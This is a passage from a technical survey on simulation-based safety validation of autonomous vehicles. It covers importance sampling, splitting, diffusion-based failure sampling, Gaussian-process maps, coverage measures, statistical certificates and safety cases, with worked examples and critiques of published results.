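| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the 0.19-second threshold, the cross-entropy estimate is 19 per cent (2.5 standard errors) below the reference. The comparison also leaves out the runs used to train the sampler, 100 rounds of 5,000. If testers had used all 600,000 runs for random simulation, the standard error would have been smaller than the cross-entropy method's at every threshold in the table. The cross-entropy method would be worth using only for rarer events or if testers could reuse the sampler.

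Training the cross-entropy sampler took far fewer runs for a second policy, which drove by camera, with 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. But there was no large reference run to check the estimates against, and the cross-entropy estimates were lower than those from random simulation at all four thresholds. At the 0.24-second threshold, cross-entropy estimated 19 dangerous runs per 100,000 and random simulation estimated 43. The cross-entropy estimates had smaller standard errors at three of the four thresholds, but a sampler that missed some failures could also produce smaller standard errors.

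Norden and colleagues later used multilevel splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. In simulated ten-second stretches of motorway driving, about one run in 10,000 brought the car within 0.1 seconds of a collision, which corresponds to once every 1,250 miles. For these events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10 compared with the same number of random runs. For events more common than one in 1,000, random simulation was more efficient.

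About 160,000 random runs served as the reference for checking the splitting estimates. Only about 16 of these runs were failures at the 0.1-second threshold, so the reference is uncertain by 25 per cent and could not reveal a small bias. The next step was to train a *normalizing flow*, a network that converts bell-curve noise into new samples resembling the failures already found. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 compared with random simulation, even when random simulation received as many runs as splitting and the flow together. The flow can still miss failures that splitting did not find, even when the variance is low.

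The sampled failures also helped explain what went wrong. They fell into four clusters, each combining direct sunlight or rain with low or high relative speed. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner did not account for this uncertainty and accelerated into that car. Tests of either component alone would not have found this fault. The simulation left out the driver-monitoring system and the radar that most cars with OpenPilot had, so one failure in 1,250 miles is not an estimate for the real product.

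### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports much larger speed-ups, testing cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic. The surrounding cars mostly drive as they do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. At all other moments, the sampling distribution q equals the natural distribution p, so those time steps do not affect the importance weight, which greatly reduces the problem of having too many disturbances.

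The method is "dense" because it trains the network only on moments from which a crash could soon follow. In one comparison, this excluded 99.3 per cent of the time steps from training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all of them, made no progress on the task.

The main simulation test used 234 million ordinary drives of 400 metres each as its reference, which is strong by the standards of this field. At a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive, the reference contains about 37 crashes. The accelerated simulation produced about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million drives, and its weighted estimate agreed with the reference. Because 37 crashes give a 90 per cent interval of about ±27 per cent, the test rules out a large error but not a moderate one. The agreement on individual crash types is weaker evidence, since each type accounts for only some of the 37 crashes.

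The reference also showed that a variant of the method, in which the network learned from runs generated by its own current version, underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the training runs with a fixed sampler.

The researchers calculated the speed-up by comparing how many drives each method needs to get a 90 per cent interval of ±30 per cent. Ordinary simulation needs about 30/P, or 190 million drives. The accelerated simulation needed 91,000, which makes it about 2,100 times faster. At a simulated roundabout, the numbers were 8.9 million and 3,760, a ratio of 2,370. These ratios count only test drives, not training. The researchers tested a second driving model without retraining the traffic, so developers may be able to train the traffic once and use it to test several systems.

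The factor of 100,000 comes from tests with a real car on two tracks, where its software reacted to virtual traffic. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with 25 million and 21 million for ordinary testing. Nobody could run millions of tests on a track, so the figures for ordinary testing must be calculated. They fit the formula 30/P with crash rates of about 1.2 and 1.4 per million tests. If those rates come from the accelerated tests, a missed type of crash would make the estimated risk too low and the speed-up too high. Unlike the factor of about 1,000, the factor of 100,000 has no independent support in simulation.

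### Work from 2026

Recent research has extended these methods to commercial software and slow simulators. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based sampler to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both found failures where random simulation found none. This is good evidence that the search works beyond academic examples, but it also meant the researchers had no reference value for the failure probability. They also looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, which could help engineers trace them to the perception software.

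If each simulation takes a lot of computing time, testers can use a fast imitation of the simulator to choose the sampling distribution q, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). A poor imitation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as testers use the real simulator to determine which sampled runs fail and q doesn't rule out any failures.

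*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs, which an approving authority could find more useful than a guarantee about averages. Such guarantees generally need a limit on how large or variable the weights can be. No useful limit exists in the pedestrian example with two failure regions and one bell curve.

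### When the disturbance model is wrong

Better sampling cannot correct an error in p, though Norden and colleagues point out that it still finds dangerous situations efficiently.

Importance sampling also lets testers measure the effect of such an error without running the simulator again. They keep the recorded runs and recalculate the weights with a different p. For the pedestrian example with one failure region, the table shows what happens if the distance error x₁ has a different standard deviation. The last column gives the expected statistical error when the tester reuses the same 480 runs:

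| Standard deviation of x₁ | Collision probability | One collision in | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 715,000 crossings | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 244,000 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 90,000 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,000 | 11% |
| 1.2 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16,000 | 14% |

If the real standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than assumed, the collision probability is 2.5 times as high. A tester who estimates the standard deviation from 50 independent measurements should expect an error of about 10 per cent. Reducing that error to 1 per cent takes around 5,000 measurements and would still leave the collision probability off by about a tenth. Once the statistical error from the simulations is down to 10 per cent, more measurements of the real sensor therefore improve the estimate far more than additional simulations do.

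Collisions depend on rare, large errors, so the estimated collision probability can be wrong even if the standard deviation is measured perfectly. Suppose fog affects 1 per cent of crossings and gives x₁ a standard deviation of 3, while in clear weather it is 0.96. The overall standard deviation is still 1, but the collision probability is about one in 3,400, or 27 times the original estimate. A tester who recorded 100 crossings would have a 37 per cent chance of recording none in fog.

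Reweighting the old runs would not give a reliable answer, because the new model puts too much probability where the sampler produced almost no runs, which makes the variance of the reweighted estimate infinite. A tester who knows about the fog can simulate foggy crossings separately. About 2.9 per cent of them end in a collision, so roughly 3,500 random runs are enough to estimate that rate with a 10 per cent error. Multiplying the rate by the frequency of fog gives fog's contribution to the total.

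## Using the three goals together

From an estimate of one collision in 90,000 crossings, engineers learn how large the problem is but not what to repair. The most likely failure does give them something to repair, but it may account for very little of the risk. Suppose one failing sequence of disturbances has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and 10,000 others have a probability of 10⁻⁹ each. The failure probability is then

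10⁻⁶ + 10,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Most-likely failure analysis returns the one sequence that is 1,000 times as probable as any of the 10,000 others, but repairing it removes only 9 per cent of the risk. Falsification needs no disturbance model, so it could have found some of these failures much earlier, but it doesn't rank them and will probably return one of the 10,000 less probable sequences.

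The best next step depends on why the 10,000 sequences fail. If one fault causes them all, fixing it removes 91 per cent of the risk. If they have thousands of separate causes, the car may have to drive more slowly. To tell these cases apart, engineers need a varied sample of failures, ideally one in which each failure appears as often as it would in reality. In such a sample of 100, about 9 would be the single sequence and 91 would come from the rest.

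### From prototype to release

Stanford AI Lab describes a design cycle in which engineers test a prototype, evaluate its performance, study its failures and then improve the design. The three goals suit different points in this cycle, mainly because they require different things:

| Stage | Goal | What testers need | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Falsification | A simulator, a requirement and limits on the disturbances | Failing runs, corrections to the requirement |
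| Stable design | Most-likely failure analysis | A disturbance model as well | Ranked failures, places to centre a sampler |
| Candidate for release | Failure probability estimation | A well-checked disturbance model and a fixed version of the software | The total risk and how much each kind of failure contributes |

An early prototype has many bugs and its software changes constantly, so a precise failure probability would soon be out of date. Before release, the overall failure probability matters more than any single failure, because someone has to decide whether that probability is acceptable.

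The pedestrian example with two failure regions shows how each step helps the next. Searches that lower the safety margin from different starting points can end at (6, 6) or at (6, −6). Both collisions are extremely unlikely, but they reveal two ways to fail. Testers can then search from these points for more likely failures, which leads them to (3, 3) and (3, −3), and centre their sampling runs there. The weights of the failing runs show that each region contributes half of the total failure probability, so a repair for pedestrians who walk more slowly than predicted would halve the risk.

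After a repair, testers should rerun the old failures to check that it worked. Passing all of those runs is little evidence about the new failure probability, because engineers designed the repair around them. Testers also need to run a new search, since the repair may have introduced a different fault.

### Drawing a varied sample of failures

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, by removing the noise in many small steps. Many image generators work this way. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained such a network to produce sequences of disturbances instead of images. The network takes a desired safety margin as an additional input, and the training proceeds as follows:

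1. Draw runs from the disturbance model, record their safety margins and train the network on them. Choose a threshold that a fixed share of the runs, such as 30 or 50 per cent, fall below.
2. Have the network generate sequences for margins spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
3. Simulate these sequences, measure their actual margins and set a new threshold in the same way.
4. Retrain the network on all runs so far with a margin below the threshold. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

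The stages resemble those of the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent many more distributions than one or two bell curves can, including ones that cover several separate failure regions.

The researchers compared this method, DiFS, with adaptive stress testing (AST) and a cross-entropy sampler that used two bell curves. To find out what the true failures looked like, they ran random simulations until they had about 1,000 failures for each system. A true failure counts as covered if a method generated at least one failure closer to it than its fifth-nearest true neighbour. These are the average results for the two largest systems, a simulated lunar lander with 400 disturbances per run and an F-16's ground collision avoidance system with 1,200:

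| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | True failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

A tester who compared the methods by the number of failures they produced would choose AST for the lander and miss nearly every kind of failure. Delecki and colleagues attribute these misses to AST's aim of finding a single most likely failure. The misses don't make AST worse at that task, but they are a reason to use it together with a sampler.

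DiFS can also miss failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* applied a similar method to a car at a crossroads, with another vehicle approaching from one of four directions. When the other vehicle came from the south, 21 per cent of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision, compared with 1,028 of 707 million random runs. The cross-entropy method found no collisions. But when the vehicle came from the west, the diffusion model covered only 43 per cent of the true collisions. The researchers knew this only because they had also carried out 50 million random runs.

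The same study found that a method that produces more failures can cover fewer kinds of failure. For vehicles from the north, the cross-entropy method produced collisions in 1.3 per cent of its runs and covered 48 per cent of the true collisions. The diffusion model produced collisions in only 0.5 per cent of its runs but covered 90 per cent of the true collisions.

### A commercial self-driving truck

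Most of this research used simple driving software. In July 2026, Hailey Warner and colleagues at Stanford and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics tested a commercial planner in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. Torc also helped fund the work. The researchers simulated a vehicle cutting in front of a truck on a highway and, at each time step, added an error to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. They used AST to search for likely errors that cause a collision and DiFS to collect different kinds of collision.

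Warner and colleagues assumed that sensor errors follow bell curves that widen with distance, rather than measuring the errors of a real sensor. The standard deviation is 0.02x + 1 along the road and 0.00625y + 0.2 across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in each direction. If the units are metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The researchers treat these errors as an upper bound, arguing that a truck whose sensor has smaller errors should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

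This is a sensible way to set a requirement before choosing a sensor, but the bound is weaker than it seems because it limits only the size of each error. The model draws a new error at every step, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Over 20 steps with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the average error is typically about 0.45 metres. A real sensor with a standard deviation of 1 metre would meet the requirement, but if its error stayed the same for all 20 steps, the average error would typically be 1 metre. The collisions in this study required errors that were mostly in one direction, so the model could well understate the danger of a persistent error.

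The table shows the results after training. The cost covers only cloud computing, at $1.20 an hour:

| | Random simulation | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Time | 26 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Average log-probability of a collision run | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |

The 94.6 per cent collision rate reflects how well the researchers tuned AST, not how often the truck crashes. In preliminary tests, they changed only AST's learning rate, which controls how quickly the network adjusts, and the collision rate varied from 3 to 96 per cent with the same truck and noise model.

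Of the results in the table, only the random simulations put an upper bound on the truck's actual failure rate, and that bound is loose. By the 3/p rule, 2,000 runs without a collision show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.15 per cent. A truck that crashed in one cut-in out of 1,000 could have passed this test. The planner is still much better than the Intelligent Driver Model, which collided in 40 per cent of random runs. Despite the title of their study, Warner and colleagues did not use importance sampling to estimate a failure probability, so they pursued only two of the three goals.

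AST is supposed to find likely failures, but its collisions were on average far less likely than those from DiFS. Run length could explain part of the difference, because the log-probabilities add up until the collision, which gives longer runs lower totals. To explain all of it, AST's runs would have to be almost twice as long as DiFS's. An average is also a slightly unfair measure for AST, which needs only one very likely failure to succeed. But the researchers report that DiFS consistently found the most likely failures as well.

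The penalty for runs without a collision probably explains part of this result. When the researchers reduced it from 10,000 to 1,000 in a preliminary test, the share of runs with a collision fell from 96 to 72 per cent, while the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,124. Testers who want the most likely failure should therefore not choose the settings with the highest failure rate.

The difference in cost per collision, 2 cents for AST and 52 cents for DiFS, matters less than it seems. At these prices, training and testing cost about $17 for AST and $20 for DiFS. The AST figure leaves out the 15 configurations that the researchers tried beforehand with 300 runs each, which would have taken about 40 hours at the speed of the main training. Another 100 copies of the same collision are worth little to an engineer, so the cost per distinct defect would be a better measure. DiFS was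 also at a disadvantage because it had only 1,000 training runs, compared with 100,000 for the lunar lander and the F-16.

### What caused the truck's collisions

DiFS produced nine collisions and ten other runs in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. Warner and colleagues calculated the deceleration the truck would have needed to avoid each collision. In four cases this exceeded 7 metres per second squared, more than the truck's brakes can deliver, so they classified these collisions as unavoidable. They classified the other five as planner failures because the truck could have stopped in time.

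The "unavoidable" collisions may have been avoidable a little earlier. On average, the required deceleration passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds about 2.2 seconds before impact. The vehicles typically collided at a relative speed of about 10.7 metres per second. At that closing speed, a truck 1.5 seconds from a collision needs to brake at only

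10.7 / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 3.6 metres per second squared

which is about half of what its brakes can do. But the truck did not know the other vehicle's true position, so the failure to brake may be due to the measurement errors. The same applies to the five planner failures. Engineers could respond by requiring a more accurate sensor or by making the planner allow for larger errors, and the classification does not show which would be better. Nine collisions are also too few to show which type is more common. A 95 per cent interval for the share of planner failures runs from about 21 to 86 per cent.

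The researchers also grouped failures by the pattern of errors that led to them. They took the error sequences from 300 collisions found by AST and applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a large set of sequences varies most. PCA might describe each sequence with two or three numbers instead of hundreds, for example one for a general shift forwards and another for a sudden jump at the end. A clustering algorithm then sorted the collisions into three groups. The researchers reversed the PCA calculation to get a typical sequence of errors for each group, which they call an *eigenfailure*. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried, including similar cut-ins.

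An eigenfailure is more useful to an engineer than a list of 300 collisions because it can serve as a compact test for the next version of the software. The largest values also tended to occur just before impact, which suggests where in the run to look. But the three groups may reflect patterns in how AST searches rather than three defects in the truck. Warner and colleagues noticed that the collision required a leftward error, but AST had also learned to add an unnecessary rightward error beforehand. Engineers can detect unnecessary errors by removing one part of the sequence at a time and rerunning the simulation. If the truck still crashes, that part was not needed, and the shorter disturbance is usually more likely to occur.

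The researchers found in the PCA that errors along the road varied more between collisions than errors across it, and concluded that they affect the outcome more. This is weak evidence, because the noise model allows much larger errors along the road, and a quantity that varies widely among collisions may hardly affect the outcome. The first three components also explain only 40 per cent of the variation in those errors, so a few typical sequences leave out much of the detail. A more reliable test would change each type of error separately and measure how often the truck crashes.

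### One map of the failures for all three goals

If testers knew exactly which disturbances cause a failure, they could achieve all three goals without running the simulator again. In the original pedestrian example, they would need only the disturbance model and a map showing the line x₁ + x₂ = 6. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that learns such a map from a small number of runs.

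The map is a Gaussian process, the statistical model also used in Bayesian optimisation. For every possible disturbance it predicts a probability of failure, f̂(x), and an uncertainty, σ̂(x). It needs only a pass or a fail from each run, so it also works when nobody has defined a safety margin. In each round, the method picks three new runs:

- one where the map is most uncertain, with more weight on likely disturbances
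- one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, where f̂(x) · (1 − f̂(x)) is highest because f̂(x) is close to 0.5
- one drawn from the predicted failure region in proportion to the disturbance model p(x)

The preference for likely disturbances in the choice of uncertain and boundary points fades over time, so the method eventually explores unlikely ones too. At the end, testers take the failures they observed, pick the one with the highest p(x), and estimate the failure probability from a grid of points:

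P(fail) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) · ĝ(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

Here ĝ(xᵢ) is 1 if the map predicts a failure at xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The grid has 250,000 points, but the simulator doesn't have to run at any of them.

Moss and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial problems, each with two disturbances and a known answer. After 999 runs, its average error was 0.7 per cent with one failure region, 0.7 per cent with two square regions and 0.1 per cent with three rounded ones. When they fitted the same kind of map to runs chosen without feedback, such as at random or on a regular grid, the errors for the first two problems were between 17 and 58 per cent. For the problem with three regions, a regular grid came within 0.3 per cent, so using feedback to choose runs made little difference there.

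They then tested each type of run separately on the problem with two square regions, using 90 runs in total. Runs drawn from the predicted failure region failed most often, 71 per cent of the time, but gave an error of 22 per cent in the failure probability. Runs near the boundary gave an error of 94 per cent because they concentrated on one region. Runs at uncertain points failed only 4 per cent of the time but gave an error of just 4.4 per cent. Using all three types together reduced the error to 3.6 per cent. With only five repetitions, this improvement is not very convincing, especially since adding just one of the other two types to the uncertain points increased the error.

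The main practical test used a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an autonomous aircraft. Xwing, which was developing such aircraft, funded the work. The method varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator generated the images. In 999 runs, the network missed the runway 571 times, whereas random simulation would have produced about 6 misses. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58 per cent after slightly more than 400 runs.

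These results show that the method finds failures efficiently, but they do not confirm the 0.58 per cent, because the researchers had no reference value for the detector. Random simulation would need about 17,000 images to estimate a probability of that size with a 10 per cent relative error. At one second per image, this would take less than five hours, so testers in a similar position should usually run this check. The 0.58 per cent is also a probability per image. A detector sees many images during one landing, and a single miss may be harmless if the detector succeeds on the next image.

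Errors in the map near the boundary cause errors in the estimate, according to *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024). If a map of the pedestrian example put the boundary at 5.9 instead of 6, the estimated collision probability would be 37 per cent too high, and at 5.5 it would be 4.6 times the true value. The weighting formula does not correct these errors. Many earlier methods also gave a single number without a range, according to *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (2023), which develops intervals based on the uncertainty of the map.

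### How many disturbances a map can handle

Moss and colleagues tested only problems with one or two disturbances. They expect the method to extend to more, such as the weather or the time of day, but their results don't show how many it can handle. The grid would quickly become too large to use, since 500 steps for each of six disturbances would give 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points. Testers could replace it with random samples. The time needed to fit the map is harder to avoid. It grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about 1,000 times as long.

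The more basic problem is that as disturbances are added, runs become so far apart that they provide almost no information about each other. With the study's settings, the map uses a correlation of about exp(−r/0.9) between the results at two points a distance r apart. If every disturbance is a standard normal variable, two random runs with d disturbances are typically √(2d) apart. Their correlation is then 0.11 for two disturbances, 0.02 for six and about two in ten million for 96, the number in one of the crossroads tests of DiFS. With that many disturbances, the map can't predict failures that haven't already been observed.

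Testers can assume a smoother map, in which distant runs remain related. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) does this and reports good results on problems with up to 6,392 variables. Those problems only required finding one very good point. Falsification is similar, so Bayesian optimisation may work for it even with many disturbances. Estimating a failure probability also requires the map to be accurate wherever failures are reasonably likely, and a smooth map can easily miss a small failure region.

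The approach is still promising when there are only a few parameters. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) varied six, including crosswind, road friction and the car's initial position in its lane, to find cases in which the car left the road. Its search needed about a hundredth of the 19,800 simulations in an exhaustive test. That is a large reduction, but an exhaustive grid is a weak baseline, and the comparison covers only finding dangerous cases, not estimating how often they occur.

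Testers can sometimes reduce a long run to a few such parameters. For example, they could describe a cut-in by the gap and the speed difference when it begins, then map which combinations end in a collision. This would work well if the truck failed whenever the gap was too small. But the collisions in the truck study depended on an unusual sequence of sensor errors, so nearly every point on the map would be a pass, and testers would still need AST or DiFS to find the failures.

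## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

An approver, such as a regulator or a company's safety board, usually sees the results after someone has decided that no more test runs are needed. A bad reason for stopping can undermine good results. Corso and colleagues describe stopping rules based on the failure probability, coverage of the disturbances, and coverage of the states that the simulation can reach.

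### Stopping at a failure probability

Testers can stop once they have high confidence that the failure probability is below an agreed threshold. The result depends heavily on which hypothesis they start from. In one example, Corso and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the system is safe enough and check whether the runs refute it. Ten runs without a failure can't refute it, so a system could pass because nobody had tested it much. For approval, the starting hypothesis should be that the system fails too often. If the threshold is one in a million, refuting that hypothesis takes 3 million runs without a failure, by the 3/p rule.

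Testers should also fix the number of runs in advance. If they check the estimate after every run and stop as soon as it falls below the threshold, they will accept too many unsafe systems, because a fluctuating estimate only has to do so once.

If the estimate comes from importance sampling, the approver should ask to see the weights. If one run carries most of the total weight, the estimate depends mostly on that run. Even when the weights are evenly spread, the sampling may have missed a failure region.

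### Coverage on a small grid

Without a disturbance model, testers can instead measure how well their runs fill the space of possible disturbances. *Dispersion* is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no run. It is hard to calculate for many disturbances, so the survey also gives an average version, measured on a grid of points with spacing δ:

coverage = 1 − (1/δ) · average of min(dⱼ, δ)

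Here dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest run. Coverage is 1 when there is a run at every grid point.

The earlier proof rules out collisions between the car and the pedestrian when both errors are between −3 and 3. But suppose the deployed software has a bug that the proof's model left out, and the car loses track of the pedestrian whenever (x₁, x₂) is within a distance of 1 of (1.5, 1.5).

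A grid with a spacing of 3 has nine points, the combinations of −3, 0 and 3. A tester runs the simulator at eight of them and makes the ninth run at (3, 2) instead of (3, 3). The point (3, 3) is then 1 away from the nearest run and the other distances are zero, so

coverage = 1 − (1/3) · (1/9) = 0.96

Moving the last run to (3, 3) raises coverage to 1. The car passes all nine runs either way, because none is close enough to (1.5, 1.5) to trigger the bug. Yet under the disturbance model, the bug affects 6.7 per cent of crossings.

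The figure also depends heavily on the grid. With a spacing of 1, there are 49 grid points, and the same nine runs have a coverage of 0.18. Testing every point on the finer grid would expose this bug, but a smaller bug could still fit between the points. With 40 disturbances, testing every combination of even three values for each would take 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, runs.

Dispersion is easier to interpret than the average coverage of 0.96, which does not show how large a failure region the runs could have missed. The nine grid points have a dispersion of 2.1, so any round failure region centred within the limits with a radius greater than 2.1 must contain a run. An approver can judge whether a smaller region would matter.

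*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the runs are spread. If a box fills 25 per cent of the space and contains 40 per cent of the runs, its discrepancy is 0.15, and the star discrepancy is the largest value for any box. Boxes with too few runs should count as well as those with too many, but the survey's printed formula leaves them out. Evenly spread runs can still miss a small failure region. If the region fills one ten-thousandth of the space, 1,000 runs drawn uniformly at random have a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

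For long runs, testers can measure coverage of the simulation's states instead. Many conceivable states may be unreachable, so coverage might never get near 1, and testers who waited for that would never stop. The survey suggests stopping when coverage hardly grows any more. If 1,000 further runs raise it from 0.410 to 0.412, the growth is two millionths per run. Such slow growth may mean that the search has covered the reachable states or that it is stuck. Running a different algorithm helps to distinguish the two, because a sudden rise in coverage would show that the first search was stuck.

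### Doubts from industry

Engineers in industry have not settled on a measure of coverage either. For *From Research to Practice*, practitioners at a large car company proposed 12 open questions about testing, half of them about when testing is complete. Five practitioners then rated the questions. One of the two rated highest, at 4.4 out of 5, was how to argue that testing is complete for an *end-to-end* system, which is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions. The researchers searched four databases and found only one study that addressed this question, compared with 16 for the other top question, how to test such systems.

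Twenty-one practitioners who assessed these studies considered most of the methods relevant but doubted whether they would work with realistic numbers of variables. Even a simple traffic scene takes many parameters to describe, and the practitioners could not tell which ones the researchers had varied or how their searches handled so many. The criticism is fair, and an approver should ask which parameters the testers varied and which they held fixed.

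Clothing colour is one parameter that is easy to leave out. The practitioners had seen perception software partly or completely miss pedestrians because their clothes blended into the background. A coverage figure based only on positions and speeds would not reveal that fault.

Engineers at the company also could not apply some of the search methods, because many of its scenarios are recordings that its tools can't freely modify. The method in the one study on completeness learns from road data how scenario parameters vary together and generates plausible variations. The practitioners liked it, but they still did not know what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, or how it relates to safety. All of them worked for one company, but other companies probably haven't solved these problems either.

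### Statistical certificates

A *statistical certificate* replaces a coverage figure with a limit on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives one for weighted runs. With confidence 1 − β,

P(fail) ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Z is the importance sampling estimate from N runs, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest weight a run could have. To limit W, the researchers draw some runs from the disturbance model. If 85 per cent of the runs come from that model, no weight can exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

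The researchers began with starting conditions that a simplified model had classified as safe, then looked for failures in a different simulation. In one test, the simplified model assumed that a car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3. The failure probability was about 0.8 per cent. The researchers treated all the starting conditions as equally likely, so this figure does not estimate the failure probability on real roads.

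In a test with a simulated drone, the certificate gave an upper limit of 1.38 per cent on the probability of failure after a million runs. Ordinary random simulation gave a limit of 1.43 per cent, and the reference value, based on 100 million runs, was about 1.37 per cent. The certificate's limit was tighter, but failures in this test were common enough for random simulation to work well.

The formula is much less useful for very rare failures. W cannot be below 1 in this method, so at 95 per cent confidence the last term alone is at least 8.6/N. Certifying a failure probability below one in a million would therefore take at least 8.6 million runs, even with an excellent sampler, whereas 3 million random runs without a failure would be enough. The formula gives such a high bound because failures might exist among cases the sampler rarely selects.

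A proof can remove some of that caution. In the pedestrian example with one failure region and a sampler centred on (3, 3), every collision has a weight below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If engineers could prove that collisions happen only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 6, they could set W to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and 480 runs would typically certify a failure probability below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Random simulation would need about 185,000 runs without a collision to support the same claim.

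The certificate is only valid if several assumptions hold:

- The runs are independent, and testers chose the sampling distribution before making them.
- Testers can calculate how likely each run is under both the disturbance model and the sampling distribution.
- The check that classifies each run as a pass or a failure is correct.

The certificate applies to a real car only if the disturbance model and the simulator also match reality closely enough. The stated confidence does not account for the chance that any of these assumptions is wrong.

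### Fitting the system to its tests

Developers can make a system pass its tests without making it much safer, and they need not intend to. Suppose they build 20 versions of their software, each of which fails in 1 per cent of situations, and test them all on the same 300 scenarios. Any one version has only a 5 per cent chance of passing every scenario. But if the versions fail in different situations, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes them all is

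1 − (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)²⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The developers would choose that version, and the 3/p rule would wrongly suggest that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. A similar problem arises if they test one system repeatedly and make small, ineffective changes after each failure. An approver should therefore ask how many versions and attempts came before the successful one.

The usual safeguard is to hold out some scenarios the developers never see. In a fresh set of 300, the chosen version would fail about three times on average. New random seeds are enough to reveal that developers have fitted a system to particular runs, but the new runs use the same simulator and disturbance model as the old ones. To find out whether the system copes with unfamiliar situations, testers should hold out whole types of scenario, such as every encounter with a school bus, and repeat some tests in another simulator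 or on a track.

Once developers have repaired a fault that a held-out set of scenarios exposed, that set can no longer provide independent evidence about the repaired version, and testers need a new one. Independent testers make it easier to keep the scenarios secret. They should also choose the disturbance limits and search settings, because a developer could otherwise pick a range in which the system is known to work.

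The study of ship collision avoidance showed that after a repair, the search for new faults has to adapt to the changed software. CoCoMagic, one of the methods in the industry review, searches for small changes to a scenario that make the new version break an expected rule when the old version does not. The practitioners thought it could help with regression testing, which checks that an update has not made the system worse.

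### The safety case

No single test can justify a claim that a car is safe, so developers combine their evidence in a *safety case*. This is a structured argument that breaks down an overall claim about safety into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Part of one for the car and pedestrian could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No collision happens if neither error exceeds 3 | Proof | The deployed software differs from the model |
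| About one crossing in 90,000 ends in a collision | Black-box estimate | A failure region that the sampler missed |
| The errors follow the disturbance model | Recorded sensor and pedestrian data | Fog that the recordings left out |
| Simulated results match real ones | Track tests of simulated passes and failures | A real collision in a case that passed in simulation |
| The collision rate stays the same after release | Reports from cars in service | A software update that changes how the car behaves |

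The claims depend on each other; the second, for example, holds only if the third does. Black-box results also belong in the last column, because falsification is an attempt to defeat a claim. If a developer reports only successful tests, the approver can't tell how hard anyone tried to find failures, so the safety case should include the unsuccessful searches for failures and their settings.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics that it must address, but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, is more specific about scenarios, which it derives from what can go wrong in perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. It concentrates on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Falsification fits this approach well, provided testers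 separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

### What authorities require

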